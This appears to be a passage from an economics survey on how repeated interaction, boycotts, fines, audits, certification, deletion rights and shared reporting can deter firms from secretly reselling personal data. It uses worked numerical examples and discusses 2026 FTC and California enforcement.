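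With L = 1, d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the suspected firm loses 1.33. A worse monitor, with d = 0.6 and f = 0.2, would require a loss of 2.5. False suspicions don't reduce the two firms' combined payoff, because one gains what the other loses, so patient firms can get close to the payoffs from full disclosure. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that commercial security ratings could serve as the monitor. A firm that has a poor rating but has reported no problems to the group may be hiding something.

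A platform where firms share their private suspicions can also support nearly full disclosure, but only if there are more than two firms. Each firm's opinion affects how the group treats the others but not its own payoff, so it neither gains nor loses by misreporting. A firm that wanted to damage a rival might well accuse it falsely, which the model leaves out. Naghizadeh and Liu also do not work out how patient the firms have to be. They cite a survey of a Swiss information-sharing centre whose members shared more, and more often, when they expected others to reciprocate.

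### What carries over to individuals

The organisations in these models exchange data with each other, so each can punish the other by withholding its own. But an individual usually supplies data in return for a service or money, and a collector with millions of records is hardly affected when one person stops. Users also usually lack a common platform on which to compare their suspicions of a collector.

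The collector can use repetition against false data more easily, by closing the accounts of people whose records look wrong. Take the website visitor from the earlier example, who earns 3 per period if she gives true details and 4 if she gives false ones. Suppose that false records fail the collector's checks with probability 0.3 and true ones with probability 0.05, and that he closes an account for good after one failure. The condition for deterring resale applies with the roles reversed, so she is truthful if

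δ ≥ 1 / ((0.3 − 0.05) × 3 + 1 × (1 − 0.05)) = 0.59.

The collector's threat to close an account is more believable than a threat from the person supplying the data would be, because the collector loses little when one account closes. The threat fails if that person can open another account under a new name.

It can also fail with people whose true data are unusual, because a check that compares a person with others is more likely to reject her if she differs from them. If her true records fail the check 25% of the time and false ones fail 30% of the time, she is better off lying, however much she values the account.

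## How a long relationship can weaken the provider's position

In the running example, every period is the same, and only the memory of past warnings carries over. A real collector also keeps the data. He can use his records to charge the provider more, and once they are nearly complete, he loses little if she leaves.

### Prices based on past purchases

In 2000, Amazon varied its DVD prices by up to 40% between customers, depending on what they had bought before. Taylor (2004) recounts in *Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information* that the company apologised after protests and refunded 6,896 customers.

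Such pricing can hurt the seller, as an invented example shows. A shop sells a product that costs nothing to make, and each customer wants one in each of two periods. Half the customers value it at 10 and half at 4, and everyone has a discount factor of 0.9. If the shop keeps no records, it earns the most by charging 10 in both periods. Only the high-value customers buy, so it earns an average of 5 per customer in each period, for a discounted total of 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5.

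A shop that keeps records can charge 10 at first, then offer a price of 4 to those who refused. If customers consider only today's price, the shop earns 5 + 0.9 × (5 + 2) = 11.3. But a high-value customer who expects the lower price can refuse the first offer and pay 4 later, which gives her 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. She will buy at once only if she gains at least 5.4 by doing so, so the first price can be no higher than 4.6.

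| Shop | Customers | First price | Second price | Shop's earnings per customer | High-value customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps no records | Either kind | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Keeps records | Short-sighted | 10 | 10 for past buyers, 4 for others | 11.3 | 0 |
| Keeps records | Far-sighted | 4.6 | 10 for past buyers, 4 for others | 8.6 | 5.4 |

Economists call this the ratchet effect. People hold back from buying today because a purchase would raise the price they face tomorrow. The shop would earn 0.9 more per customer if it could commit to ignoring past purchases. Without a binding promise, it can't earn that extra 0.9 by charging 10 twice, because anyone who refused the first offer would look like a low-value customer, and the shop would then cut the price to 4.

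In a model with two types of customer and no discounting, Acquisti and Varian (2001, *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*) prove that a seller who can commit to his prices never gains by basing them on past purchases if customers are far-sighted and each value the product the same every time. In the example, such a seller would earn 10 by always charging 10, and 8 by always charging 4. The best scheme that sorts customers earns 9, which is the average of those two amounts and so cannot exceed the larger one.

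With the example's values and discount factor, the shop earns more by keeping records than by promising to forget if more than about 77% of customers are short-sighted. Record-keeping can make these customers pay much more. If only 30% of customers valued the product at 10, a shop without records would charge everyone 4. A shop with records would charge 10 at first, and short-sighted high-value customers would pay 10 twice instead of 4 twice.

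Records can also improve the service. Suppose there are again equal numbers of each type and no discounting, but recommendations raise a keen reader's value from 7 for her first purchase to 10 for her second, while others value each purchase at 4. Sorting customers then earns the shop 9, against 8.5 from the best plan that treats everyone alike. Acquisti and Varian find that such improvements make price discrimination profitable only if keen customers benefit more from them than others do.

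The shop may also sell its customer list to another firm. In Taylor's model, what a customer buys from one firm helps a second firm predict what she will pay for its own product. If customers do not expect the list to be sold, the first firm often charges a high price just to learn who will pay it. If they do expect it, enough high-value customers refuse to buy at a high price that the list becomes worthless. The first firm would then like to promise confidentiality.

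Such a promise may not hold if the firm goes bankrupt. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had told customers that it would never share their information. When it failed in June 2000, its creditors regarded the customer list as one of its most valuable assets, and only a legal challenge by the US Federal Trade Commission stopped the list from being sold.

*On the Optimality of Privacy in Sequential Contracting* (Calzolari and Pavan, 2006) finds that the first seller does best to offer a customer full privacy when three conditions hold: he has no stake of his own in the second sale, her values for the two products are positively correlated, and her preferences in the second relationship are separable (roughly, her first purchase does not change how much she wants the second product). If any condition fails, disclosure may be better for the first seller, even if the second firm pays nothing for the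 information, and it can sometimes benefit everyone.

A longer horizon does not remove the ratchet effect. *Price Cycles in Markets with Customer Recognition* (Villas-Boas, 2004) studies a seller who stays in business indefinitely while generations of customers come and go. The seller cannot tell a newcomer from someone who refused to buy last time, so a customer can wait for the newcomers' price. According to *Transparency of Behavior-Based Pricing* (Li, Li and Wang), the seller has to cut his first price to discourage this, and earns less than if he had charged everyone the same.

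Li and colleagues suggest that firms keep such records because customers often cannot see whether a particular firm does so. If customers in the example believed that the shop kept no records, they would pay 10 at first, and secret records would earn the shop an extra 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per customer. The shop's claim to keep no records is therefore believable only if keeping them costs more than that. If records cost less, the shop could reassure customers by charging everyone 4 in the first period, because it would then learn nothing from its records. Firms would not need this discount if a rule forced them to disclose their record-keeping, which is why Li and colleagues find that such a rule raises profits and hurts consumers.

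### When customers can stay anonymous

A customer can delete cookies or pay with a single-use card number to stop a shop from recognising her. *Who Benefits from Online Privacy?* (Taylor and Wagman, 2008), an early version of work later published with Vincent Conitzer, examines what happens when this is costly. If it is free, every customer who buys does it, so the shop has no records to use and earns as much as if it could have promised not to use them. In the example above, free anonymity would raise the shop's earnings from 8.6 to 9.5 and reduce a far-sighted high-value customer's gain from 5.4 to 0.

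Each customer protects herself, but when they all do so, the shop no longer has a reason to offer a low first price. In an extension where a company sells anonymity and chooses its fee, Taylor and Wagman find that the company charges the shop and lets customers use the service free, since the shop is the one that gains.

In *The Value of Anonymous Option* (Li and Zhang, 2025), the shop itself lets a customer either buy anonymously or disclose data when she buys that reveal exactly how much she values the product. If she discloses, the shop charges her that full value next time. The shop usually gains from offering the anonymous option.

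The customers who value the product most buy anonymously. In the second period the shop cannot tell them from people who did not buy, so it charges a high price to everyone it does not recognise, and customers gain no bargain by waiting. Customers in the middle would not buy at that price anyway, so they lose nothing by disclosing their data, apart from any dislike of disclosure itself, and a discount compensates them for that.

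The two models can be compared when customers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, nobody discounts the future and disclosure does no direct harm. The figures below are two-period totals per potential customer, and the last row is calculated from Li and Zhang's equilibrium conditions.

| What the shop can learn | Shop's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only who bought, with free anonymity | 0.50 | 0.25 |
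| Who bought, with no way to stay anonymous | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Each buyer's exact value, with no way to stay anonymous | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Each buyer's exact value, unless she buys anonymously | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Customers do worst in the last row, although it gives them the most choice. The shop charges about 0.33 in the first period, but in the second it charges 0.97 to anyone it does not recognise. Its advantage shrinks if it can tell anonymous buyers from people who did not buy. It then has a reason to offer the non-buyers a lower price, so customers start waiting for that price again.

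In both papers, far-sighted customers gain from being hard to sort. The shop gives them a discount because it still has something to learn about them, and the discount ends when it has nothing left to learn.

### Each disclosure reveals less than the last

Ichihashi (2022), in *Dynamic Privacy Choices*, follows one consumer and one platform over an unlimited number of periods. The consumer has a fixed trait, such as a political leaning, which the platform tries to estimate. Her activity on the platform provides a noisy reading of it. If her activity in a period is a and the platform adds noise with variance γ to protect her, the error in that reading has variance 1/a + γ. The uncertainty left after t periods, σₜ², follows from

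1/σₜ² = 1/σ₀² + 1/(1/a₁ + γ₁) + … + 1/(1/aₜ + γₜ).

With an initial variance of 1, an activity level of 1 and no added noise, the uncertainty remaining after t readings is 1/(1 + t). The first reading removes 0.5, the second 0.17 and the tenth 0.009.

The consumer benefits from using the service in each period. She is also harmed in proportion to everything the platform has learned so far, even in periods when she stays away. She cannot undo the harm from what it already knows, so her decision depends only on how much more it would learn today.

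For example, say the provider gains 1 per period from using the service, loses 4 per period for every unit of uncertainty the platform has removed, and considers only the current period. An unprotected first reading would mean a loss of 2, so she would stay away. The platform therefore adds just enough noise to reduce the loss to 1.

| Period | Noise added (γ) | Uncertainty left | Her payoff if she uses the service | Her payoff if she stops |
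|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | −1.67 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | −2 | −2.67 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | −2.20 | −3 |

From the third period on, the platform no longer needs to give the provider any protection. She would have been better off never joining, but at each point she does better by continuing than by stopping.

Ichihashi proves that if the platform can commit to its future policy, a far-sighted consumer loses all her privacy in the end, just as a short-sighted one does. This holds however patient she is and however much she values her privacy. If she values it highly, the platform has to offer more protection at first and withdraw it later.

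The provider's foresight helps the platform in one respect. If the platform commits to collecting a great deal later, today's disclosure seems less important to her. A reading that would remove 0.5 of the uncertainty on its own reduces the final uncertainty by only 0.009 if she is going to provide nine others anyway. Ichihashi compares the pattern to addiction, since using the service today makes her worse off in future but more willing to continue.

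The same reasoning complicates regulation. If a law fixed the amount of noise for all periods, consumers who cared little about privacy would join and gradually reveal everything, while those who cared a lot would never join. Requiring more noise would make the service better for consumers but would also attract people who had stayed away, and they too would eventually lose their privacy.

Facebook's history fits the model loosely. Its 2004 privacy policy ruled out using cookies to collect private information about users, but by 2020 the policy allowed cookies that tracked people on other websites as well. Competition, technology and the company's growth could also explain the change. In the model, someone who shares freely today may still care a great deal about privacy but have little of it left to protect.

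### If the platform can commit only briefly

Many platforms would probably be punished for breaking their current policy, but they can revise it next year. Ichihashi models this by letting the platform commit to a policy for only one period at a time. His sharpest results assume that the consumer either uses the service fully or not at all.

One possible outcome is the gradual loss of privacy described above. If the two sides are equally patient, the platform does as well as if it could commit forever. It has no reason to depart from the plan, because learning more now reduces the protection it must offer later.

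If the platform knows little about the consumer at first and her discount factor is at least 1/2, there is also an equilibrium in which the platform never learns anything about her. It offers complete privacy in every period, and she uses the service fully. If the platform tried to collect even a little data, she would refuse to use the service, because she would expect to lose all her privacy eventually.

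With a service worth 1 per period and δ = 0.9, she gives up 1 by refusing for one period and keeps a future worth 9. If she accepts a slight loss of privacy, she gets almost 1 today. From then on, however, the platform offers only as much protection as it needs to keep her, and the rest of the relationship is worth almost nothing to her. She therefore refuses. (The comparison between 9 and 1 becomes a tie at δ = 1/2, which is where Ichihashi's condition comes from.)

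The provider's threat to leave is credible because she would leave only briefly. She could not credibly threaten to leave for good, since the platform could add enough noise to make returning worthwhile.

A platform's weakness in making promises can thus protect the consumer, provided she expects the worst from any first step. But once the platform has learned enough about her, this equilibrium disappears. In the only remaining equilibrium, the platform collects everything and offers no protection, while she uses the service fully. A new platform may therefore have to respect her privacy when an established one does not.

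### How a growing file weakens a boycott

Ichihashi does not study resale or boycotts, but his model suggests a reason why boycotts may fail to deter resale. The deterrence condition for a boycott assumes that the collector loses all of v when the provider leaves. If he keeps earning from her old data after she leaves, he loses only what new data would have added. With the earlier figures for the warning sign (d = 0.3 and f = 0.05), no boycott deters a resale worth 2 once the value added by new data falls to 0.4 per period.

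To see how quickly this could happen, suppose the collector earns 10 per period for each unit of uncertainty he has removed about a fixed trait. The provider makes one accurate report per period, so the collector's income starts at 5, as in the running example. She notices a resale with probability 0.3 and leaves for good if she does. She never has a false alarm. With δ = 0.9, the collector loses the following amounts when she leaves.

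| Reports made so far | Collector's loss if she leaves | Expected cost of a resale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A resale worth 2 would leave the collector worse off through the fifth report and better off from the sixth. In practice, the gain from resale may also rise, since a fuller file is worth more to a buyer. If the provider would stop sharing once she expected a resale, and both sides could foresee when that would be, cooperation would unravel backward from that point, as it does when both sides know the last period in advance.

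The conclusion assumes that the collector needs only data from her. If he also earned 0.75 per period by showing her advertisements, he would lose at least 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 if she left, and the boycott would deter him however complete his file was. A data broker who never deals with her again has no such income to lose.

### Data that age and data that people can delete

Most data lose value with time. A person's date of birth and genes stay the same, but her address, income and shopping plans do not. Ichihashi extends his model to a trait that drifts. If a fraction φ of its current value carries over to the next period, the platform's uncertainty grows between readings from σ² to

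φ²σ² + (1 − φ²)σ₀².

The parameter φ measures how persistent the consumer's trait is. When φ = 1 the trait is fixed, and when φ = 0 today's data reveal nothing about tomorrow's trait. Between these values, the platform learns more about the consumer over time, but never everything. In one version of the model, Ichihashi shows that a more persistent trait makes the consumer worse off and the platform better off.

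Ageing also makes the threat of a boycott effective again, except for traits that hardly change. If φ = 0.9 in the illustration, each report keeps removing about 0.13 of the uncertainty however long the relationship has lasted. The collector would then lose about 44 if the provider left, because his old file would soon be out of date. Even with φ = 0.99, he would lose about 13, twice what is needed to deter the resale.

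*Dynamic Pricing for a Two-Sided Data Market Platform* (Bo, Yang and Huang, 2026) models the ageing of a platform's whole stock of data, which loses a constant share of its volume over time. The platform replaces what is lost by buying from people who arrive at random and sell if the price covers their loss of privacy. A platform whose stock shrank by a tenth each month would have to buy 100 new records a month to keep 1,000.

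More data improve the product that the platform sells, but each addition costs more to store and manage than the last. In the paper's numerical examples, the platform's profit peaks at a certain stock of data and falls beyond it. A platform buys aggressively while it is small and concentrates on controlling costs once it has passed this peak. Providers as a group therefore have the most bargaining power while the platform is growing. A single provider has little at any stage, because another will soon arrive to replace her.

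Being able to demand deletion would give the provider a stronger threat than ageing does. In the illustration with a fixed trait, the collector loses 3.2 if the provider leaves after ten reports. If she could also make him delete everything he had learned from her, he would lose 85, and even a 30% chance of detection would easily deter the resale. The short-sighted consumer in the earlier table would also benefit, because she would delete her data in the second period instead of accepting a payoff of −1. The platform would therefore have to keep her total privacy cost from exceeding the value of the service.

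That assumes deletion works. Ichihashi excludes deletion from his model because data often outlast a consumer's relationship with a platform. Third parties may already hold copies, and other users may remember what they saw. A provider who suspects a secret resale has no obvious way to check that the collector has erased his own copy, and the collector would still have what he has learned from other people's data.

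Deletion can also hurt customers when the collector uses the data to set prices. Erasing a purchase record for free has the same effect as buying anonymously, which in Taylor and Wagman's model raises the shop's profit and removes the customers' discount. However, the right to erase data later can make people more willing to share it in the first place. Li and Zhang describe a 2023 model by Ke and Sudhir in which customers can erase their data after learning how much they value a personalised product, and nobody uses an anonymous option at the start.

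### A broker who cannot bind his future offers

The shop that could not promise to forget earned less as a result. A data broker selling to firms may avoid this loss. In *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment*, a broker negotiates with a producer whose costs he does not know. A producer with low costs can profitably serve more consumers, so it will pay more for a long list of them. If the producer rejects an offer, the broker can make another, but he cannot commit to its terms in advance.

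The economist Ronald Coase predicted in 1972 that a seller of a durable good who cannot commit to keeping his price high has to start with a low one, because buyers will wait for the price cut they know will come. The broker can avoid this problem if he can offer a menu of lists and prices at once. Every producer then buys immediately, and the broker earns as much as he would with full commitment.

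If the broker can make only one offer at a time, his earnings depend on what the producer expects. For example, suppose a third of producers have low costs and would pay 6 for a list of rich consumers and 4 more for a list of poorer ones. The rest have high costs, would pay 4 for the first list and have no use for the second. If the broker sells both lists together for 4, he earns 4 per producer. With a menu, he could charge 4 for the first list alone and 8 for both, and earn an average of 5.3 per producer.

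Now suppose the broker makes one offer at a time, with δ = 0.9. He first offers both lists, and if the producer refuses, he makes a second offer at a price of 4. If a low-cost producer expects the second offer to contain only the first list, waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to it, so it will pay up to 8.2 for both lists now, and the broker earns 5.1 on average. If the producer expects the second offer to contain both lists, waiting is worth 5.4, so it will pay only 4.6 now. The broker would then earn 3.9 on average, so he does better to sell both lists to everyone for 4 straight away.

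Both expectations can be correct. By the time of the second offer, only high-cost producers remain. They do not care whether the second list is included, and adding it costs the broker nothing, so he is willing to do whatever the producer expected. The paper proves that if the players are patient enough, any payoff between the low one and the commitment payoff can arise in this way. The broker keeps to the more profitable plan because, if he departed from it, producers would expect the generous offer from then on.

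Buyers' expectations of a broker can therefore also affect the people whose data he holds. In the running example, if his reputation among buyers raised his gain from a resale by a third, from 2 to 2.7, providers with the same imperfect warning sign could deter him only if his δ were at least 0.70, instead of 0.63.

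## Audits, fines, certificates and shared records

When a boycott is too weak to deter a resale, an outside enforcer can make up the difference. If audits catch a resale with probability a, and the regulator then fines the collector F, he protects the data as long as

g ≤ L + aF,

where L is the future trade that he expects a resale to cost him. In the running example, a resale earns him g = 2. If audits catch one resale in twenty and he has no trade to lose, the fine has to reach 2/0.05 = 40. A one-period boycott by a provider who notices three resales in ten costs even a very patient collector only about 1.5. That is not enough to deter him, but it leaves only 0.5 for the fine to cover, so a fine of 10 will do.

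| Expected loss of trade | Fine needed if audits catch 1% of resales | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 10 | 2.5 |

These illustrative fines are per provider. A collector who resells the data of a million people gains 2 million, so a fine alone would have to total 40 million to deter resale. A fixed fine therefore deters large collectors less than small ones.

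Making the collector compensate the provider is usually not enough to deter resale. She loses 4 from a resale, so a collector who only has to repay her loss will still resell unless he expects to be caught more than half the time. Delay also weakens a fine. If he pays four years after the resale and discounts future payments by a tenth a year, the fine of 40 has to rise to 61 to deter him as much.

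Fines have an advantage over boycotts when warning signs are unreliable. Suppose the provider complains to a regulator after every warning but keeps sharing, and investigations always uncover the truth. With d = 0.3 and f = 0.05, a fine of 6.7 deters resale, and an honest collector never pays it. The mildest effective boycott costs the two sides a combined 0.64 per period in lost trade. Investigations would take place in 5% of periods, so they are cheaper than the boycott if each costs less than 0.64/0.05 = 12.8.

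### Monitoring, liability and security standards

According to CUHK Business School, Yao concludes that liability fines are not enough by themselves but could work alongside regulatory monitoring. The condition above suggests why. When customers cannot tell which of several firms leaked their data, L is small, and a is also small because a complaint gives a court little evidence against any one firm. If a is zero, even a very large fine deters nobody. An auditor who inspects one firm's records can identify a resale even when many other firms hold the same data.

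A regulator also cannot make up for rare audits with a fine larger than the firm can pay. If a collector with no trade to lose can afford only 10 per provider, audits have to catch 20% of resales.

Liability rules can also affect whether a firm shares data. *Regulating Data Privacy and Cybersecurity* (Lam and Seifert, 2023) models a firm that may share its customers' data with a third party. Hackers who break into the firm can then attack the third party. The firm pays for the damage from the first attack, and customers bear the damage from the second. Some customers foresee this when they decide whether to use the service, while others ignore it. In the model, the firm invests too little in security, and it shares too much data unless nearly all its customers foresee the risk.

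A simplified example shows how regulation can fail to work as intended. Suppose that sharing data earns the firm 1 per customer, hackers break in with probability 20%, and the second attack would cost each customer 10. The expected harm from sharing is then 2 per customer. Assume that the firm loses sales worth this harm multiplied by the fraction of customers who foresee it. The firm shares if 40% foresee it, because it loses 0.8 per customer and earns 1, but not if 60% do, because it then loses 1.2.

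Now a minimum security standard reduces the chance of a break-in to 15%. The expected harm falls to 1.5, and the loss of sales in the 60% case falls to 0.9. This is less than the firm's gain of 1 from sharing, so the firm starts sharing. Customers then lose 1.5, which offsets some of the benefit of better security. Lam and Seifert find that a standard can produce the best attainable result in some settings but leads to wasteful sharing in others.

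Making the firm liable for both attacks would stop it from sharing in this example, since it would pay 2 to earn 1. In the full model, such liability improves welfare only if it stops the sharing. Educating customers about the risk tends to reduce welfare unless it also stops the sharing. If customers can take their own precautions, the firm spends less on security.

### Who certifies the certifiers

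A certificate spares customers from judging a firm's security themselves, but they have to trust whoever issued it. A certifier can take a bribe, or save money by not checking. *Trusting Privacy in the Cloud* (Prüfer, 2014) cites a 2011 study by Edelman which found that certified sellers are sometimes less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Prüfer proposes a scheme for firms that store people's files online. A user gets u from the service, pays p, and loses s if her data leak. If the firm prevents leaks with probability σ, her net gain is

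u − (1 − σ)s − p.

Suppose u = 10 and users' losses from a leak are spread evenly from 0 to 20. Without a certificate, users expect the firm to spend nothing on security (σ = 0). Its best price is then 5, and only a quarter of users sign up. With a credible certificate that σ is 0.75, everyone signs up at the same price. Revenue per potential user rises from 1.25 to 5, and the firm would lose that gain if it lost the certificate. Certification therefore raises v, the income at stake in the deterrence condition.

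The firm may want a stricter certificate than its users do. At σ = 0.9 it could charge 8 and still serve everyone, but people who hardly mind leaks would pay for security they do not value. Users' average gain would fall from 2.5 to 1.

In Prüfer's scheme, a non-profit association sets the standard and licenses independent, for-profit certifiers. Its board includes representatives of both firms and users, and the users have a veto. The association picks a certifier at random for each audit. The firm pays a membership fee to the association, which pays the certifier, so the firm does not pay its certifier directly.

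Users who think that a certified firm falls short can complain. The association then checks whether the certifier followed the auditing procedure. If the certificate was false, it withdraws the certificate, bans the certifier for good and gives the user a replacement service. A certifier who is paid R for an audit that costs c thus saves c by skipping it, but loses all later profits. It audits honestly if

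δ(R − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ c, which means R ≥ c/δ.

If an audit costs the certifier 9 and δ = 0.9, the association has to pay at least 10 per audit, so that the certifier has a profit of 1 per audit to lose. The firm's membership fee covers this payment plus the costs of licensing certifiers and investigating complaints. If those costs are 2 and 3, the fee is 15. When there are more certifiers than audits, each certifier has less future work to lose, so the payment has to be higher. With twice as many certifiers as audits, it has to be at least 11.

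The calculation assumes that users always discover a false certificate. If they noticed only one in ten, the association would have to pay 19 instead of 10. This is a serious weakness when firms resell data secretly, because users may never learn that they have grounds to complain. A single bribe of 5 also raises the necessary pay, but only to about 10.6 if detection is certain.

The scheme can also fail if firms don't join because they can't recover the certification fee. This happens when the service is worth little to users or when too many certified firms share the market. Subcontractors are another weakness, since a firm may pass files to a company that passes them on again. Prüfer would let certified firms use only certified subcontractors, because the weakest one determines how safe the data are.

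### Enforcement by a community

A provider who deals with a collector only once cannot boycott it afterwards, but other people can if they find out what it did. In 1992, Michihiro Kandori showed that a community can sometimes enforce honesty without any records. Anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating everybody else, their partners do the same, and cooperation collapses. People stay honest because they fear starting this chain reaction.

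The threat is not always believable. Kamei and Nesterov (2024), in *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner’s dilemma game*, consider eight people who meet in random pairs. With their payoffs, nobody gains by cheating first if δ is at least 0.574 and everyone else follows the rule. But if δ is 0.84 or higher, a player whose partner has just cheated can do better by continuing to cooperate, which slows the collapse. In data markets, the equivalent threat would also be unfair, because people would punish one firm for reselling data by withholding their data from honest firms.

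A central record lets people punish only the cheat, even when they do not know one another's histories. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast described such a system in 1990 in a model of private judges at the medieval Champagne fairs. Before making a deal, a trader pays the judge to check whether the other trader has an unpaid judgment against him. Only someone who has made this check can later ask the judge for damages, so traders have a reason to pay for it. A cheat who refuses to pay damages goes on the record, and others then refuse to trade with him.

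### Getting people to report honestly

Shared records are useful only if people report what happened to them. Peer prediction, which pays people when their reports match, relies on customers having similar experiences. A collector may resell one customer's data and protect another's, so two honest reports may differ.

Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, rely instead on repeat customers of the same seller. After each transaction, the seller can admit a failure and refund the customer. If he claims that the service was good, the customer reports whether she agrees. If she doesn't, one of them is lying, so the seller's reputation suffers and the customer pays a small fine. In one equilibrium, the seller makes an effort every time and admits the failures he could not prevent, because a dissatisfied customer would leave.

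In other equilibria, customers put up with some cheating because complaining costs them a fine and leaving costs them more. They tolerate less cheating when they have better alternatives. For example, if good service is worth 20 to a customer, the seller charges 10 and a fully reliable rival charges 11, she will tolerate bad service at most one time in twenty. Customers can also limit cheating by complaining every time despite the fine, because the seller eventually realises they will always complain and stops cheating them. A customer will do this if the fines cost her less than the cheating would.

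The scheme suits deliveries better than data, because Jurca and Faltings assume that the customer recognises bad service with certainty and that the seller eventually learns of every failure. A provider who gets a burst of spam may report the collector in good faith even though the collector did nothing wrong, and the scheme would then punish them both.

Kamei and Nesterov tested how much a small cost discourages reporting. They put 360 students at the University of York into groups of eight and paired them at random within their groups in each round of a prisoner's dilemma. After each round, the game continued with probability 95%. Two cooperators each earned 25 points, and two defectors each earned 10. In four of the five treatments, a player could report what her partner had just done. Reporting was either free or cost one point, and the report went either to the partner's next partner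 only or to all later partners. The software allowed only true reports.

| Cost of a report | Who saw it | Share of partners reported | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting possible | Nobody | None | 35% |
| Free | Next partner | 72% | 50% |
| Free | All later partners | 78% | 58% |
| 1 point | Next partner | 21% | Not significantly above 35% |
| 1 point | All later partners | 28% | Significantly above 35% |

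Charging players one point, worth less than a penny, to report a partner cut reporting by more than half. But when the record was permanent, players who had to pay to report gradually learned to cooperate, and in later games they did so about as often as players who could report for free. Cooperators whose partner had cheated were the most willing to pay, and reported 56% of the time. Defectors reported less than a fifth of their partners.

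A reporting rate of 28% might be enough to detect resale in a data market. Suppose a collector has 100 customers, and each independently sees a warning with probability 0.3 if he resells their data and 0.05 if he doesn't. If 28% of those who see a warning report it, five or more reports arrive in 93% of periods when he resells everyone's data, but in only 1.4% of periods when he is honest. Five or more reports therefore have a likelihood ratio of nearly 70, compared with 6 for one customer's warning. If the customers use different combinations of firms, the record may also reveal which firm the complainants have in common.

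The collector could avoid attention by reselling only a few records at a time. If he resold ten customers' data, the expected number of reports would rise only from 1.4 to 2.1, though his gain would also be a tenth as large.

### When only recent conduct is visible

A long memory matters even more when customers also learn from each other's choices. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2019) studies a patient seller who meets a new buyer in each period. The buyer sees the seller's last K actions and the choices of all earlier buyers. She thinks there is a small chance that the seller is the type that always supplies high quality. The seller earns 2 if he supplies high quality and the buyer trusts him, and 0 if he supplies low quality and the buyer stays away.

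If buyers could see the seller's whole history, a patient enough seller would earn at least about 2 per period in every equilibrium. With a limited record, he earns 0 in some equilibria, however large K is. In those equilibria, buyers learn that he is reliable, but so slowly that his early losses cancel his later gains. Being more patient does not help him, because buyers learn more slowly as his patience increases.

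A website that showed the last hundred complaints rather than the last ten might therefore do little to help an honest newcomer in a market where people expect the worst. Pei suggests giving buyers evidence about current quality instead, for example by inspecting a small fraction of products and certifying the good ones. With only two levels of quality, such evidence guarantees a patient seller a high payoff if and only if some of it could never appear when quality is low. Certificates meet this condition only if nobody can forge them or attach them to bad products.

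### Enforcement in late 2026

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used several of these methods in recent cases. It alleged that General Motors and its OnStar service sold data on the locations and driving behaviour of people in millions of vehicles without properly telling them or getting their consent. Insurers can use such data to set rates. A final order now bans the company from sharing certain data with consumer reporting agencies, and the proposed order set the ban at five years. The order lowers g because it removes a group of buyers. Another final order bans the data broker Mobilewalla from selling sensitive location data. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) reports that a settlement proposed in May 2026 would put similar limits on the broker Kochava and require it to assess its suppliers.

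California has added fines, which are the F in the condition. *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), from the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, reports that General Motors paid the state $12.75 million in a separate case. If that case had concerned a million drivers, the fine would have been $12.75 per driver, and a firm that expected to be caught one time in twenty would have counted it as an expected cost of about 64 cents per driver.

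The car-rental company Hertz was fined partly for failing to process browser signals that opted customers out of data sales. In the same month, CalPrivacy ordered the clothing retailer Filson to stop selling data from customers' devices to advertising firms until it could certify that it complied with the law. Filson paid only $217,987 because it could not afford a multi-million-dollar fine. The order to stop selling does not depend on what a firm can pay, and it removes the firm's gain from resale for as long as it lasts.

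An outsider can test whether a website obeys an opt-out signal, but not whether a firm has secretly passed on a file. These cases are therefore weak evidence that the chance of catching a hidden resale, a, has risen much.

California's Delete Act targets data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Brokers must register each year and state what kinds of data they collect and whether they shared any with recipients such as foreign actors or developers of generative AI. The registry gives everyone the same information, which makes monitoring more public and may raise d. But the brokers write the entries themselves, and CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) reports that some have been wrong. The fine for a wrong entry is $200 a day, or $73,000 a year, which a large broker could easily afford.

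From 2028, brokers will also need an independent audit every three years, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*. This should raise *a*. But if brokers choose and pay their own auditors, they will recreate the conflict of interest that Prüfer's association is meant to prevent.

The deletion system, DROP, lets a Californian reach every registered broker with a single request. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and delete the data, with some exceptions. The fine for failing to do so is $200 per request per day. Barnes & Thornburg's *California’s DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026) calculates that a broker who ignored 5,000 valid requests for 45 days could owe $45 million.

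Deletion also lowers g, because a broker will pay less for a record he must soon erase. If a record would have earned him a steady income for two years but he has to delete it after three months, its value to him falls by seven-eighths. In the running example, g would fall from 2 to 0.25, and even a one-period boycott would deter the resale.

So far, this affects few records. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), over 550,000 people had signed up by early October 2026. That is about 1.4% of the state's population. At least 100 brokers had deleted data about 70% of those who signed up. The file a collector sells on all his Californian customers would lose little value if 1.4% of its records were deleted. Data that a person gave directly to a firm are also exempt, so the collector who first received them can keep his own copy.
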